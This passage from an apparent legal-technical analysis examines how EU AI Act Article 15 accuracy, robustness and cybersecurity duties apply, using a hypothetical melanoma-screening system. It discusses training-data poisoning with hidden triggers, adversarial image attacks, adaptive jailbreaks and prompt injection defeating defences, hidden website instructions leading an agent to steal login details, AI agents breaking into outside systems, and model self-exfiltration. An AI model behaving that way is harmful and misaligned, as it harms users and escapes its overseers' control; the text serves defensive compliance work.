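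A provider should therefore have to show that the trade-off exists in its own system before relying on it. The mole company would have a weak case, because asking for a second photograph improves results on blurred photographs without making the model worse on clear ones. If no such measure existed, the company could rely on the "appropriate balance" between requirements in Article 9. It should then report its results on both clear and blurred photographs, since patients with clear ones would get less accurate results so that the others could get better ones.

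### What Spain's AI agency tells providers

AESIA's guide is not legally binding, but it offers providers a procedure while they wait for European standards. The agency last revised it on 10 December 2025, before the committee split the draft standard on accuracy and robustness that the guide treats as its main reference. Providers should:

1. set robustness objectives and choose measures for them
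2. plan experiments using statistical, formal or practical methods, or a combination
3. run the experiments and record the data and results
4. analyse the results against the chosen measures
5. interpret them, including how they change over time
6. decide whether the system is robust enough, and return to an earlier step if it isn't

The technical documentation should give the minimum acceptable value for each robustness measure. If the provider can no longer guarantee a value, it should make sure the deployer can alert a human operator or, where appropriate, stop the system. AESIA also wants tests to run on hardware with the same computing capacity as the final installation, because a slower machine or less precise arithmetic can change the results.

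In one of its examples, software is meant to detect false reports to the police. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5 per cent of the words at random and checks whether the classification changes. In another, an employee promotion system lists staff who have less information on file than average, so that someone can fill the gaps before the system ranks them unfairly. Both examples start from a mistake that could hurt a particular person, which makes them more useful than a general instruction to test for noise.

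Because the last step sends providers back to try again, the mole company would need fresh photographs for its final test, or it might pass by luck. Some of the guide's other advice is doubtful. It lists ordinary performance measures such as the F1 score as measures of robustness, but these show robustness only when a provider compares them before and after a disturbance. It also suggests software licences with ethical conditions as a possible route to certifying robustness, but a licence that forbids harmful uses does not help a system detect melanoma in a blurred photograph.

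### Standards for particular uses

AESIA leaves each provider to list the disturbances and set the minimum values. Tamponi and colleagues want layered standards to cover more of this. General standards would set common terms and principles. More specific ones would list the relevant disturbances in each field, explain their causes and recommend ways to reduce them. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of tests, benchmarks and good practice, and providers could add new methods and experience to it.

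A standard for skin imaging could, for example, require tests on blur, body hair and different skin tones, and specify how to blur the photographs. A company could then no longer get better results by choosing easier pictures. The Commission's request to the standards bodies allows such specifications where relevant. The Commission's in-house research service prefers a small number of general standards, with additions for particular sectors only when strictly necessary. That would be quicker than writing separate standards for every field, and even the general robustness standard is late.

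The repository could be updated faster, but it would need independent reviewers, because providers have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass. It would also carry less legal weight, because its contributions would only be informative, whereas providers that follow a cited standard gain a presumption of conformity. If the mole company took its blur test from the repository, it would still have to convince a notified body or an authority that the test was suitable.

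## Judging whether cybersecurity matches the threat

The mole company can count how many blurred photographs nurses take, but it can't predict how often someone will try to deceive its system, because attackers choose when and how to attack and change both when a defence blocks them. Article 15(5) therefore requires security solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" rather than setting a tolerable rate of successful attacks.

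CEN's draft standard prEN 18282 sets out a procedure for applying this phrase. The draft went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, about three months before work started on the separate standards for accuracy and robustness. The German enquiry ended on 15 July, and the catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

### The steps in the draft standard

A provider that follows the draft works through seven steps:

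1. describe the circumstances in which the system operates and the assets that need protection
2. look for AI-specific vulnerabilities
3. identify the threats that could exploit them
4. determine which risks are relevant and whether they are acceptable
5. choose and carry out measures
6. test the system and compare the results with acceptance criteria
7. document all of this, including what the instructions for use must tell deployers

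The draft distinguishes a system's environment (long-term factors such as a hospital's network) from its circumstances (short-term conditions). If a clinic lets temporary workers upload photographs during a staff shortage, the system's environment stays the same but its circumstances change, so the company may need to reconsider its measures.

In the fourth step, the company could underrate a risk by counting only the harm to itself. CEN's draft defines cybersecurity risk by the loss or disruption that an incident causes, and a note to the definition refers to harm to an organisation, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. If someone tampers with the mole system so that it misses more melanomas, patients may die while the company loses very little. The company should rate that risk by the harm to patients. The draft allows this, since its introduction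 mentions harm to health and fundamental rights and its results feed into the provider's general risk management.

The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as passwords and server protection. If a thief uses a stolen password to enter the company's server and replace the model, the server's conventional security has failed first. Article 15(5) covers that failure too, because its first sentence refers to system vulnerabilities of every kind. Following only prEN 18282 therefore covers only part of what Article 15(5) requires of a provider.

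### Five problems and five kinds of measure

The draft sorts AI-specific problems into the five classes that Article 15(5) lists. According to the project proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the drafters started from the March 2024 text of the Act and the Commission's draft request.

| Class | Meaning in the draft | Example in the mole system |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data that train the model or that it consults in use | Someone changes the diagnoses attached to training photographs |
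| Model poisoning | Manipulating the model's parameters, design, training process or ready-made components | A purchased image model contains hidden behaviour |
| Adversarial inputs | Making a small change to an input that causes very different, unwanted behaviour | An altered photograph of a melanoma passes as harmless |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting sensitive information about the training data, parameters or workings of the system | An outsider finds out that a patient's photograph was in the training data |
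| Model flaws | Exploiting a weakness in the model's design, settings or implementation | The model relies too much on the ruler that doctors lay beside suspicious moles |

The term "data poisoning" covers more here than in the Act, which mentions only training data. The broader meaning matters for systems that look up information while they work, such as a recruitment assistant that reads company documents before ranking applicants.

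Nolte and colleagues criticise the term "model flaws" as vague, and the draft only partly clarifies it. Its definition covers weaknesses that somebody exploits, but a note adds that flaws exist independently of any attack. The mole system's reliance on rulers is an accuracy problem that the company has reason to fix even if nobody exploits it. It also becomes a security problem once an outsider could use it to change a result.

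For each class, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks, 25 clauses in all. The last four kinds of measure matter because prevention sometimes fails. Detection means identifying an attack or an attempted attack, for example by monitoring the data or the system's behaviour. Controls limit or contain the consequences over time.

Article 15(5) refers only to technical solutions, but the draft sensibly adds organisational ones. For example, requiring two people to approve every change to a diagnosis costs little and may protect training data better than any software.

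### Tampered photographs in the training data

Suppose the mole company trains its model on 50,000 photographs, including 5,000 bought from an outside image library, and someone with access to the library labels some of the melanomas as harmless.

The assets are the photographs, their diagnoses and the finished model. The relevant circumstances are that many clinics contribute to the library and that the company retrains its model every year. The vulnerability is that the company accepts the library's diagnoses without checking them. The threat might come from an extortionist or from a former library employee whose password still works.

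To rate the risk, the company estimates that 500 false diagnoses would lower sensitivity from 90 to 84 per cent. The health service would then miss 12 more of its 200 melanomas. If other health services use the same model and together screen five million people a year, a single act of tampering would cause 600 more missed melanomas in a year. At a 2 per cent yearly chance of such an attack, the expected harm is 12 missed melanomas a year.

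The 2 per cent is little better than a guess, because there is hardly any record of such attacks on medical software. With a chance of 0.2 per cent the expected harm would be about one missed melanoma a year, and with 10 per cent it would be 60. The company can estimate the consequences far better than the probability, so the severity of the harm should carry most weight in the rating. Even the lowest figure justifies a cheap check. Its measures might be:

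- **Prevent:** accept only diagnoses that a biopsy has confirmed, and record who changes them
- **Detect:** compare a random sample of diagnoses with the original biopsy reports
- **Respond:** withdraw the affected version and send patients to a doctor in the meantime
- **Resolve:** remove the false data, retrain the model and test it again
- **Control:** limit the share of training data that comes from any one source, and keep the doctor's review

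A random check of 300 of the library's 5,000 diagnoses would almost certainly expose an attack that used 500 false ones. The chance of finding at least one falls to about 95 per cent with 50 false diagnoses and about 27 per cent with five.

Five false diagnoses among 50,000 would normally do little damage, but a skilled attacker might use a few photographs to make the model fail only in special cases, such as when a photograph contains an unusual mark. The company's accuracy test would not reveal this if no test photograph contained the mark, because the system would still find 180 of the 200 melanomas and pass.

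CEN's draft therefore puts tests of resistance to poisoning in a separate category. The company could plant known false diagnoses in a copy of its own data, retrain the model, and see whether its checks find the false diagnoses and how much they worsen the model's performance. Suppose repeated tests show that 50 false diagnoses lower sensitivity by one percentage point and 500 lower it by six. If the company tolerates a drop of up to two points, the system withstands the attack with 50 false diagnoses but not the one with 500.

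A security threshold thus needs two figures, one for the strength of the attack and one for the damage it may do. The company can defend a criterion of 50 false diagnoses because the sample check would catch the larger attack before training. Without that check, the criterion would leave patients exposed to the most harmful attack.

### The draft's two concessions

The introduction to the draft contains two principles that qualify the rest of it. One is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk, so the measures cannot guarantee protection against every attack. This is hard to dispute, and it fits the reading of Article 15(5) under which a successful attack does not by itself prove a breach of the article. It does little to excuse careless providers, because the draft still expects evidence-based mitigation in line with the state of the art. For example, a company that never checked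 a diagnosis could not defend itself by saying that some attacks will always succeed.

The other concession, which will matter more in practice, lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in its technical documentation. Suppose the mole company builds on a ready-made image model whose developer keeps the training data secret. The company cannot inspect those data for tampering, but it could test the finished model for odd behaviour or switch to a more open supplier.

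Some rule of this kind is necessary because defences mature at different speeds, and a rigid list would exclude systems for which nobody has yet developed a suitable technique. But the wording is unclear about which providers must be able to attain the technique. If this depended on each provider's own budget, patients of small firms would get less protection than patients of large ones. A better test would be what a competent provider in the field could do, as under Article 9.

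The wording also does not require the alternative to protect people as well as the technique it replaces. A provider could record that checking diagnoses was too expensive, hold a training day for staff instead and claim to have followed the draft. An assessor should reject that, because the system must still reach the appropriate level under the Act. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's concept of risk to two principles of EU law, proportionality and precaution. Proportionality supports the concession, but precaution suggests that if no alternative gives comparable protection against a serious harm, the provider should narrow the intended purpose or wait.

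### Whether the "objective criteria" are thresholds

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". A developer might hope that these criteria include figures, such as the minimum share of tampered photographs that a check must find.

The criteria are more likely to work like questions on a checklist. "Does the provider record who changed each diagnosis?" is an objective question, but a yes establishes only that the records exist, not that anyone reads them.

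The length of the clause on acceptance criteria in CEN's draft is also a reason to expect little from it. The clause starts on the same page as those on exploitation testing, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker) and general documentation requirements. That leaves room for a rule on how providers should set their criteria, but hardly for figures covering five classes of problem in systems as different as mole scanners and credit scoring. The draft also links risk acceptance to the provider's wider risk management, where the companion draft prEN 18228 lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

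The checklist that Punzi and colleagues wrote for recruitment systems likewise asks the provider which threshold shows an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Leaving out fixed figures makes sense because a score that shows strong protection against today's attacks may mean little against next year's. The criteria could still be valuable if they made providers write down, before testing, the assumed attack, the tester's access and the tolerated damage. An assessor could then repeat the test and could object that the assumed attack was too weak.

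### What the tester knows about the system

Random tests can show that accidental failures are rare, but they cannot show that successful attacks will be rare, because an attacker searches for an input that works and can then reuse it.

How well an attacker searches depends on what he knows. Suppose testers try to hide the 180 melanomas that the mole system normally detects by making small changes to the photographs:

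| What the testers can see | Melanomas they hide | Sensitivity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public product description | 4 | 88% |
| The system's answer to each photograph | 27 | 76.5% |
| The whole model and its defences | 108 | 36% |

The software is the same in every row. If the company has set a minimum of 75 per cent for photographs under attack, the software passes under the first two assumptions and fails badly under the third. A figure for resistance to attack is therefore meaningless unless the provider also reports what the testers knew. The draft has a clause on such assumptions.

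The right assumption depends partly on how the company delivers the model. If it installs the model on computers in every clinic, an outsider may well obtain a copy, so the last row applies. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the middle row may be more realistic. But a single theft would permanently end the model's secrecy, so the draft is right to count copying a model as a confidentiality attack.

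Under a stricter rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An image model has no equivalent of a key, so applying the rule literally might keep most image models off the market, including ones that nobody has much reason to attack. The company should still run the test with full access, because it shows how much of the system's security depends on secrecy.

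Access makes a difference only if testers use it to adapt their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined defences for language models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material the model reads. Stronger attacks that adapted to the defences got past them. A defence can thus do well against a fixed set of known attacks but much worse against someone who has studied it. Researchers had earlier seen the same pattern in image classifiers, so it is relevant to the mole company too.

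A provider that tests its defence only against attacks published before the defence existed will probably overstate its security. But when testers adapt their attacks to the defence, a company that hires better testers gets a worse score, so a careful company may look less secure than a careless one. Adaptive testing also has no natural end, because another week of work might always uncover another weakness.

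Both problems become smaller if the provider specifies the testers' skills, access and working time beforehand. The mole company could then report how many melanomas two specialists with full access managed to hide in ten days. Makers of safes use similar ratings, based on how many minutes a safe resisted an expert with specified tools. These ratings let a buyer compare two safes, though they don't guarantee that either will never be opened.

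### Harm without an attacker

Article 15(5) covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties". No such party directed the AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. If a high-risk system caused harm in the same way, there would have been no attack on it for its provider to stop, so paragraph 5 would not apply on its ordinary meaning.

Reading "cybersecurity" to cover harm without an attacker would strain the Act's wording, although one can argue for it because the Act aims to protect people, who can be harmed whether or not there is an attacker. The narrow reading also leaves less of a gap than it seems to, because the duties on faults in paragraph 4 and on foreseeable risks in Article 9 apply in both cases. A provider whose agent does damage on its own initiative would more naturally have to answer under those duties.

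The position is different for the owner of the system that an agent enters. Suppose another company's agent gets into the mole company's server during a badly configured test and changes the model, though nobody meant any harm. Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties, which would hardly describe the testers, but the article uses "unauthorised", and the article prevails over the recital. The mole company therefore has to protect its system against such accidents too. CEN's draft uses "malicious" in its definition of cybersecurity and "unauthorised" in its introduction, and the drafters would do well to use "unauthorised" in both.

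Agents can also do harm when an attacker takes them over. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details and code. Article 15(5) would cover an attack like this on a high-risk system, since a third party caused it. But the paper argues that the article's list of vulnerabilities suits agents poorly. The list covers tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, while a hijacked agent may combine many steps that each look harmless.

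The list is open-ended, so a provider cannot ignore this danger because the Act doesn't name it. The draft standard goes further than the Act by defining both direct prompt injection and the indirect kind used against Google's agent. But its clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long, and testers who examine one input at a time may still miss a harmful sequence.

### Meeting Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act

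The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its Annex I requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", the same open wording as Article 15. The Act also sets more specific duties. Manufacturers must assess the security risks, deliver products with secure default settings and release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

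The last duty is difficult to apply to AI. Researchers know that small changes to a photograph can mislead most image models, so on a strict reading hardly any such model could go on sale. But the definition of "exploitable" covers only weaknesses that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". A weakness that requires control over a camera inside a locked clinic may fall outside that definition, while the same weakness in a phone app that accepts pictures from anyone would probably be covered.

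Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system within that Act's scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies the following conditions. The product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must each meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

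Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, concludes that the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical and methodological content to a term that the AI Act left open. The Cyber Resilience Act does supply a method, but the firm's summary of its Article 12 omits the third condition, which refers the manufacturer back to Article 15 of the AI Act for the level it must demonstrate. Recital 77 of the AI Act likewise treats a system as compliant only "in so far as" the declaration of conformity shows it. Under the same recital, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so an assessment that covers passwords and software updates but not training data cannot satisfy Article 15.

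The mole company cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulation. A recruitment system that employers install on their own computers could use it. If employers reach the system only through a website, it may be a cloud service outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and its provider would then have to prove compliance with Article 15 directly.

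Products that qualify normally follow the AI Act's assessment procedure. An exception applies to products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as some whose main function is to control access to other systems. Even if the AI Act would let providers assess these products themselves, they may have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure for the security part.

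Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for listed uses. The Cyber Resilience Act's standards are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first of them in November 2026. That standard sets out generic principles, and more than 30 others are to follow. None of the Commission's example product types, such as door locks, routers and browsers, resembles a system that ranks people.

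Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, providers can also rely on a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme. A certified system is presumed to conform to the requirements of Article 15 that the certificate covers. This could help the mole company, provided the scheme tested for problems such as poisoned training data as well as ordinary software vulnerabilities.

### The "adequate" level for the largest models

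Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. The choice of "adequate" over "appropriate" seems to matter little. The larger difference from Article 15 is what the provider has to protect. Article 15 is mainly about people who manipulate a system in use, while Article 55 is largely about theft. Someone who copies the parameters of a very capable model can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere, and the developer cannot recall it.

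The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes this duty more specific. Independent experts, whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, drafted its safety and security chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that developers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

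A developer that signs the Code must define a security goal that states the kinds of attacker its protection should withstand. *Regulating AI Agents* lists the measures that follow from the goal, including access controls, encryption and hardened interfaces. Developers must also arrange independent testing and simulated attacks. The protection must last until the developer publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them.

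The Code addresses two dangers that Article 15(5) covers poorly or not at all. The first is misuse by insiders. Article 15(5) refers to third parties, and an engineer at the mole company who tampered with the training data would not obviously be one. The second is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the developer's control without any human attacker. Developers of the most capable models therefore have to guard against some of the model's own behaviour as part of their security work.

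The Code is also stricter about substitutes. A developer can depart from the listed measures, but its alternatives must achieve the same objectives. Adding that condition to prEN 18282 would close the gap left by the words "not reasonably attainable".

The Code still sets no numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed, and each developer chooses its own security goal. But naming the attackers makes that choice easier to test and criticise. The mole company could write that its system must withstand a hospital employee with ordinary access and a criminal group with a stolen copy of the model, but not a foreign intelligence service. An assessor can then recruit testers who match that description and ask whether excluding the intelligence service is reasonable. It probably is for software that checks moles, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that foreign governments have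 good reason to steal.

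## Declaring the level and maintaining it after release

A provider has to put its test results in the instructions for use, so that deployers, such as the health service that buys the mole system, know what performance to expect. It also has to include them in the technical documentation as evidence for authorities and notified bodies.

### The instructions and the technical file

Article 15(3) requires the instructions to declare the system's accuracy, but not its robustness or cybersecurity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page adds both, and requires the instructions to give the level at which the provider tested the system and the level "which can be expected". These levels may differ, as they did for the eye-screening software in the laboratory and in clinics. The instructions must therefore also name known and foreseeable circumstances that affect performance, such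 as blurred photographs.

The provider must finish the technical documentation before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date, and hold it for the authorities for ten years after release. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics in this documentation. The mole company could explain that sensitivity matters because a missed melanoma can kill, and specificity because every false alarm takes up an appointment. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

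The technical file must also give the expected accuracy for relevant groups, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, but the instructions must include these figures only "when appropriate". Clinics don't normally see the technical file, so a company could record a weakness on dark skin there and never tell the people using the system. That would be hard to defend, because a clinic that knew about the weakness could send those patients straight to a doctor.

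### A poor declaration and a good one

A poor declaration for the mole system would be "95% accurate at detecting melanoma". The system's plain accuracy at the standard setting is 95 per cent, but the statement would mislead most readers into thinking that it finds 95 melanomas in 100, when it finds 90. Recital 74, on the European Commission page, urges providers to avoid "misleading statements".

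A good declaration might contain these entries:

| Subject | Entry in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Use | Adults' moles, photographed by a trained nurse with the specified camera; a doctor reviews every result |
| Test result | On clear photographs at the standard setting, the system found 180 of 200 melanomas (90%, lower confidence bound 86%) and cleared 94,810 of 99,800 people without melanoma (95%) |
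| What to expect | Among 100,000 people, 200 of them with melanoma: about 5,170 people flagged, and 20 melanomas among the people cleared |
| Blurred photographs | Sensitivity of 78%; take another photograph when the software asks for one |
| Dark skin | 9 of 10 melanomas found, too few to establish the sensitivity; a doctor should examine these patients whatever the result |
| Altered photographs | Testers who could see only the system's answers hid 27 of the 180 melanomas |
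| Upkeep | Check the camera's colours monthly; the company retrains the model yearly within stated limits |

The entry on altered photographs could interest an attacker, so the company should keep the testers' methods in the technical file. Article 13 requires instructions to be "concise" and "complete", but a busy nurse may not read all seven entries, so the company could put the expected numbers and the two warnings about patients and photographs on the first page.

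### Whether the figure is a promise

Under the AI Act, a declared sensitivity of 90 per cent is closer to a forecast than a guarantee, since it describes the performance deployers can expect. A patient whose melanoma the system missed cannot prove a breach from the figure alone, because a system with that sensitivity still misses about one melanoma in ten. A single clinic will also struggle to prove a breach from its own results. Even if the true sensitivity is 90 per cent, the system will detect 16 or fewer melanomas at about 13 per cent of clinics with 20 cases each.

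The provider must still make sure the system performs as declared after release. Suppose sensitivity settles at 87 per cent, below the declared level but above the company's minimum of 85. The system may still be accurate enough, but its instructions are now wrong. The company should first find the cause and try to restore the declared level. If it could always just correct the instructions and tell its customers, the duty to "perform consistently" would mean very little. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

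Declaring 90 per cent together with the lower bound of 86 is a more honest way to protect the company than declaring 80 per cent. A cautious lawyer might advise 80 because the system will nearly always exceed it, but that figure is below the level the company expects and would give a health service comparing products a false picture.

A contract can turn the forecast into a guarantee. If the purchase agreement promises 90 per cent, the health service may have a claim under national contract law when the system falls short. The agreement should specify how many cases count as a fair test and who confirms the diagnoses. The Act does not affect EU consumer protection law, so a company that sells a mole app directly to the public may be held responsible for its advertised figure under those rules too.

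### What providers and deployers must monitor

Performance can fall without any change to the software, for instance when clinics buy new cameras or start screening older patients. *Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints isn't enough. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. Each provider needs a monitoring plan, for which the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses apply. The mole company can build this into the monitoring system that medical device law already requires.

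The deployer holds most of the useful data. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the health service must follow the instructions, monitor how the system operates, and make sure any input data it controls suit the intended purpose. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system.

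These duties leave two gaps for the mole company. Deployers must pass on information "where relevant", but the article doesn't mention biopsy results, and the company can't calculate sensitivity without them. It should therefore secure these results through its contracts, within the limits of data protection law. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a missed melanoma may come to light two years later. If the logs have been deleted by then, nobody can reconstruct how the system scored it. The article requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for cancer screening should mean several years.

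### A monthly alarm

Suppose the company's customers together screen 25,000 people a month, of whom 50 have melanoma, and the company learns of all 50. At the declared sensitivity of 90 per cent, the system should detect about 45. The company decides to investigate whenever it detects 40 or fewer. If the cases are independent of each other, the probability of an alarm is:

P(alarm) = Σ C(50, k) × sᵏ × (1 − s)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 40

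Here, s is the true sensitivity, k is the number of melanomas detected, and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 50. The table shows the result for this rule and three alternatives.

| Alarm at or below | False alarms at 90% | Alarms after a fall to 85% | Alarms after a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 detections | 0.9% of months | 12% | 42% |
| 40 detections | 2.5% | 21% | 56% |
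| 41 detections | 5.8% | 33% | 69% |
| 42 detections | 12.2% | 48% | 81% |

With the alarm at 40, the company can expect a false alarm about once every three and a half years. It has a 56 per cent chance of noticing a fall to 80 per cent within one month and a 91 per cent chance within three. Each month of delay means about five more missed melanomas. With the alarm at 42, the company would notice the fall sooner but have a false alarm roughly every eight months, and staff who investigate too many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

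The company can reduce this conflict by matching its response to the result. At 42 detections, it might only check the cameras and the quality of recent photographs, which is cheap. At 40, it could start a full investigation and warn the clinics.

Detecting small declines takes more cases. If the company also counts detections over each quarter, it has 150 cases and can set an alarm for 127 detections or fewer. That gives false alarms in about 2.6 per cent of quarters. If accuracy falls to 80 per cent, the alarm catches it in about 94 per cent of quarters, and if it falls to 85 per cent, in nearly half. Using both rules would catch sudden failures quickly and slow ones eventually, with slightly more false alarms.

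### Melanomas that surface late or never

The calculation assumes that the company hears about every melanoma, which is its weakest point. Patients whom the system flags see a doctor and may have a biopsy within weeks. Patients whom it clears go home, and a missed cancer comes to light only when it grows or another doctor notices it. If r is the share of missed melanomas that the company hears about in time, the sensitivity it observes is:

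Observed sensitivity = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

Suppose the true sensitivity has fallen to 80 per cent, so the system finds 40 of the 50 melanomas. If only four of the ten missed cases have surfaced, the company sees 40 detections among 44 known cases, or 91 per cent. The system appears slightly better than declared, although it is missing twice as many melanomas as the declared level implies. If no missed case ever surfaced, the observed figure would be 100 per cent however many melanomas the system missed.

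The company could check each month's patients against a cancer registry for a year before judging the system's results for them. That gives a more reliable figure, but after a fall to 80 per cent the system would miss about 60 more melanomas before the first result arrived. Having doctors re-examine a sample of cleared patients is faster but expensive.

Other signals are available immediately, such as the number of people the system flags each month. At the declared level it should flag about 1,290, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 70. A sudden drop to 1,100 would suggest that something had changed, perhaps the cameras. But if the system only became worse at recognising melanomas, the number would fall by about five, too small a change to notice. Counting flags is therefore useful alongside follow-up of cleared patients but can't replace it.

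### Reporting serious incidents

Providers must report some failures to the authorities as well as investigate them internally. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link with its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure.

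The mole company reports much less under this article because its system is a medical device. It would report a death after a missed melanoma under the medical device rules, and only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. If monitoring showed that the system missed far more melanomas on dark skin than on light skin, the company could have to report the same failure under both laws.

It is harder to say when a statistical pattern becomes an incident. Wrongly rejecting one job applicant may be an ordinary error, but repeatedly rejecting qualified older applicants may break discrimination law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for potentially harmful patterns. That purpose favours reporting once the provider has good evidence of a pattern, without waiting for a court to confirm the breach.

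After a report, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A company that normally releases fixes overnight should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

### When a change needs a new assessment

Correcting or improving a high-risk system after release can make a new conformity assessment necessary. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, such a change requires a new assessment even if only the current deployer will go on using the system.

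| Change to the mole system | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A security update that leaves every answer the same | No new assessment |
| Yearly retraining within the limits of an assessed plan | No new assessment |
| A switch to the cautious setting, which the assessment covered | No new assessment |
| A new setting that misses more melanomas | New assessment |
| Accepting phone photographs, which the intended purpose excluded | New assessment |

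The word "affects" leaves room for dispute, because an update that helps a model find more melanomas also affects its accuracy. Requiring a new assessment for every improvement would discourage companies from making them. But average accuracy can rise while results on dark skin get worse, so the company has to test each skin tone separately before it treats a change as harmless.

Providers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes, and their effect on performance, at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical file. A model retrained once a year may not "continue to learn", but it probably doesn't need the exemption because the definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes to any system.

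A plan has to specify both the change and the performance, so "We may improve the model from time to time" would not qualify. The mole company could specify that it will add only photographs with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, keep the same camera and purpose, and test each version on at least 200 new melanomas. It would release a version only if the lower bound for sensitivity reached 85 per cent and specificity stayed at 94 per cent or more. The instructions must also tell deployers about these planned changes.

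The plan should compare each version with the one that the notified body assessed. If it instead allowed a loss of one percentage point from the previous version, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90 to 85 per cent without breaking the rule.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but leaves fewer changes to reassess later. In one of his examples, a retailer buys a system for screening job applicants, then uses it to judge employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to count as a substantial modification. He finds it less clear whether the same is true if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model.

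A vendor that offers customers an adjustable cut-off should assess the whole range, so that a customer's choice within it is a foreseen change. A replacement model that significantly alters accuracy is much harder to treat as planned, unless the plan specified tests that any new model had to pass. If another company supplies the model, the vendor may not even know it has been replaced. Punzi and colleagues warn that providers who rely on another company's model may lack the technical information they need to show compliance, both before and after release. As amended, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and its model supplier on information and technical access. The provider should use that agreement to require notice of every new version.

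Even a well-planned update can cause errors in another company's product. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates its model under an assessed plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, so the first provider should warn the hospital before the update, and the hospital should test the two systems together before relying on the new ratings.

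## How authorities and courts judge the level afterwards

If a provider misses or ignores a failure after release, a national market surveillance authority can examine the system and decide whether its level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity was appropriate. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority. A rejected job applicant, for example, can complain without having a contract with the provider.

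No authority or court has yet decided a case under Article 15, because the article does not bind anyone until 2 December 2027. The enforcement procedures came earlier, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for one of them. Many countries were slow to prepare. In April 2026 the Commission listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those appointments still awaited final adoption.

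### From a suspicion to an order

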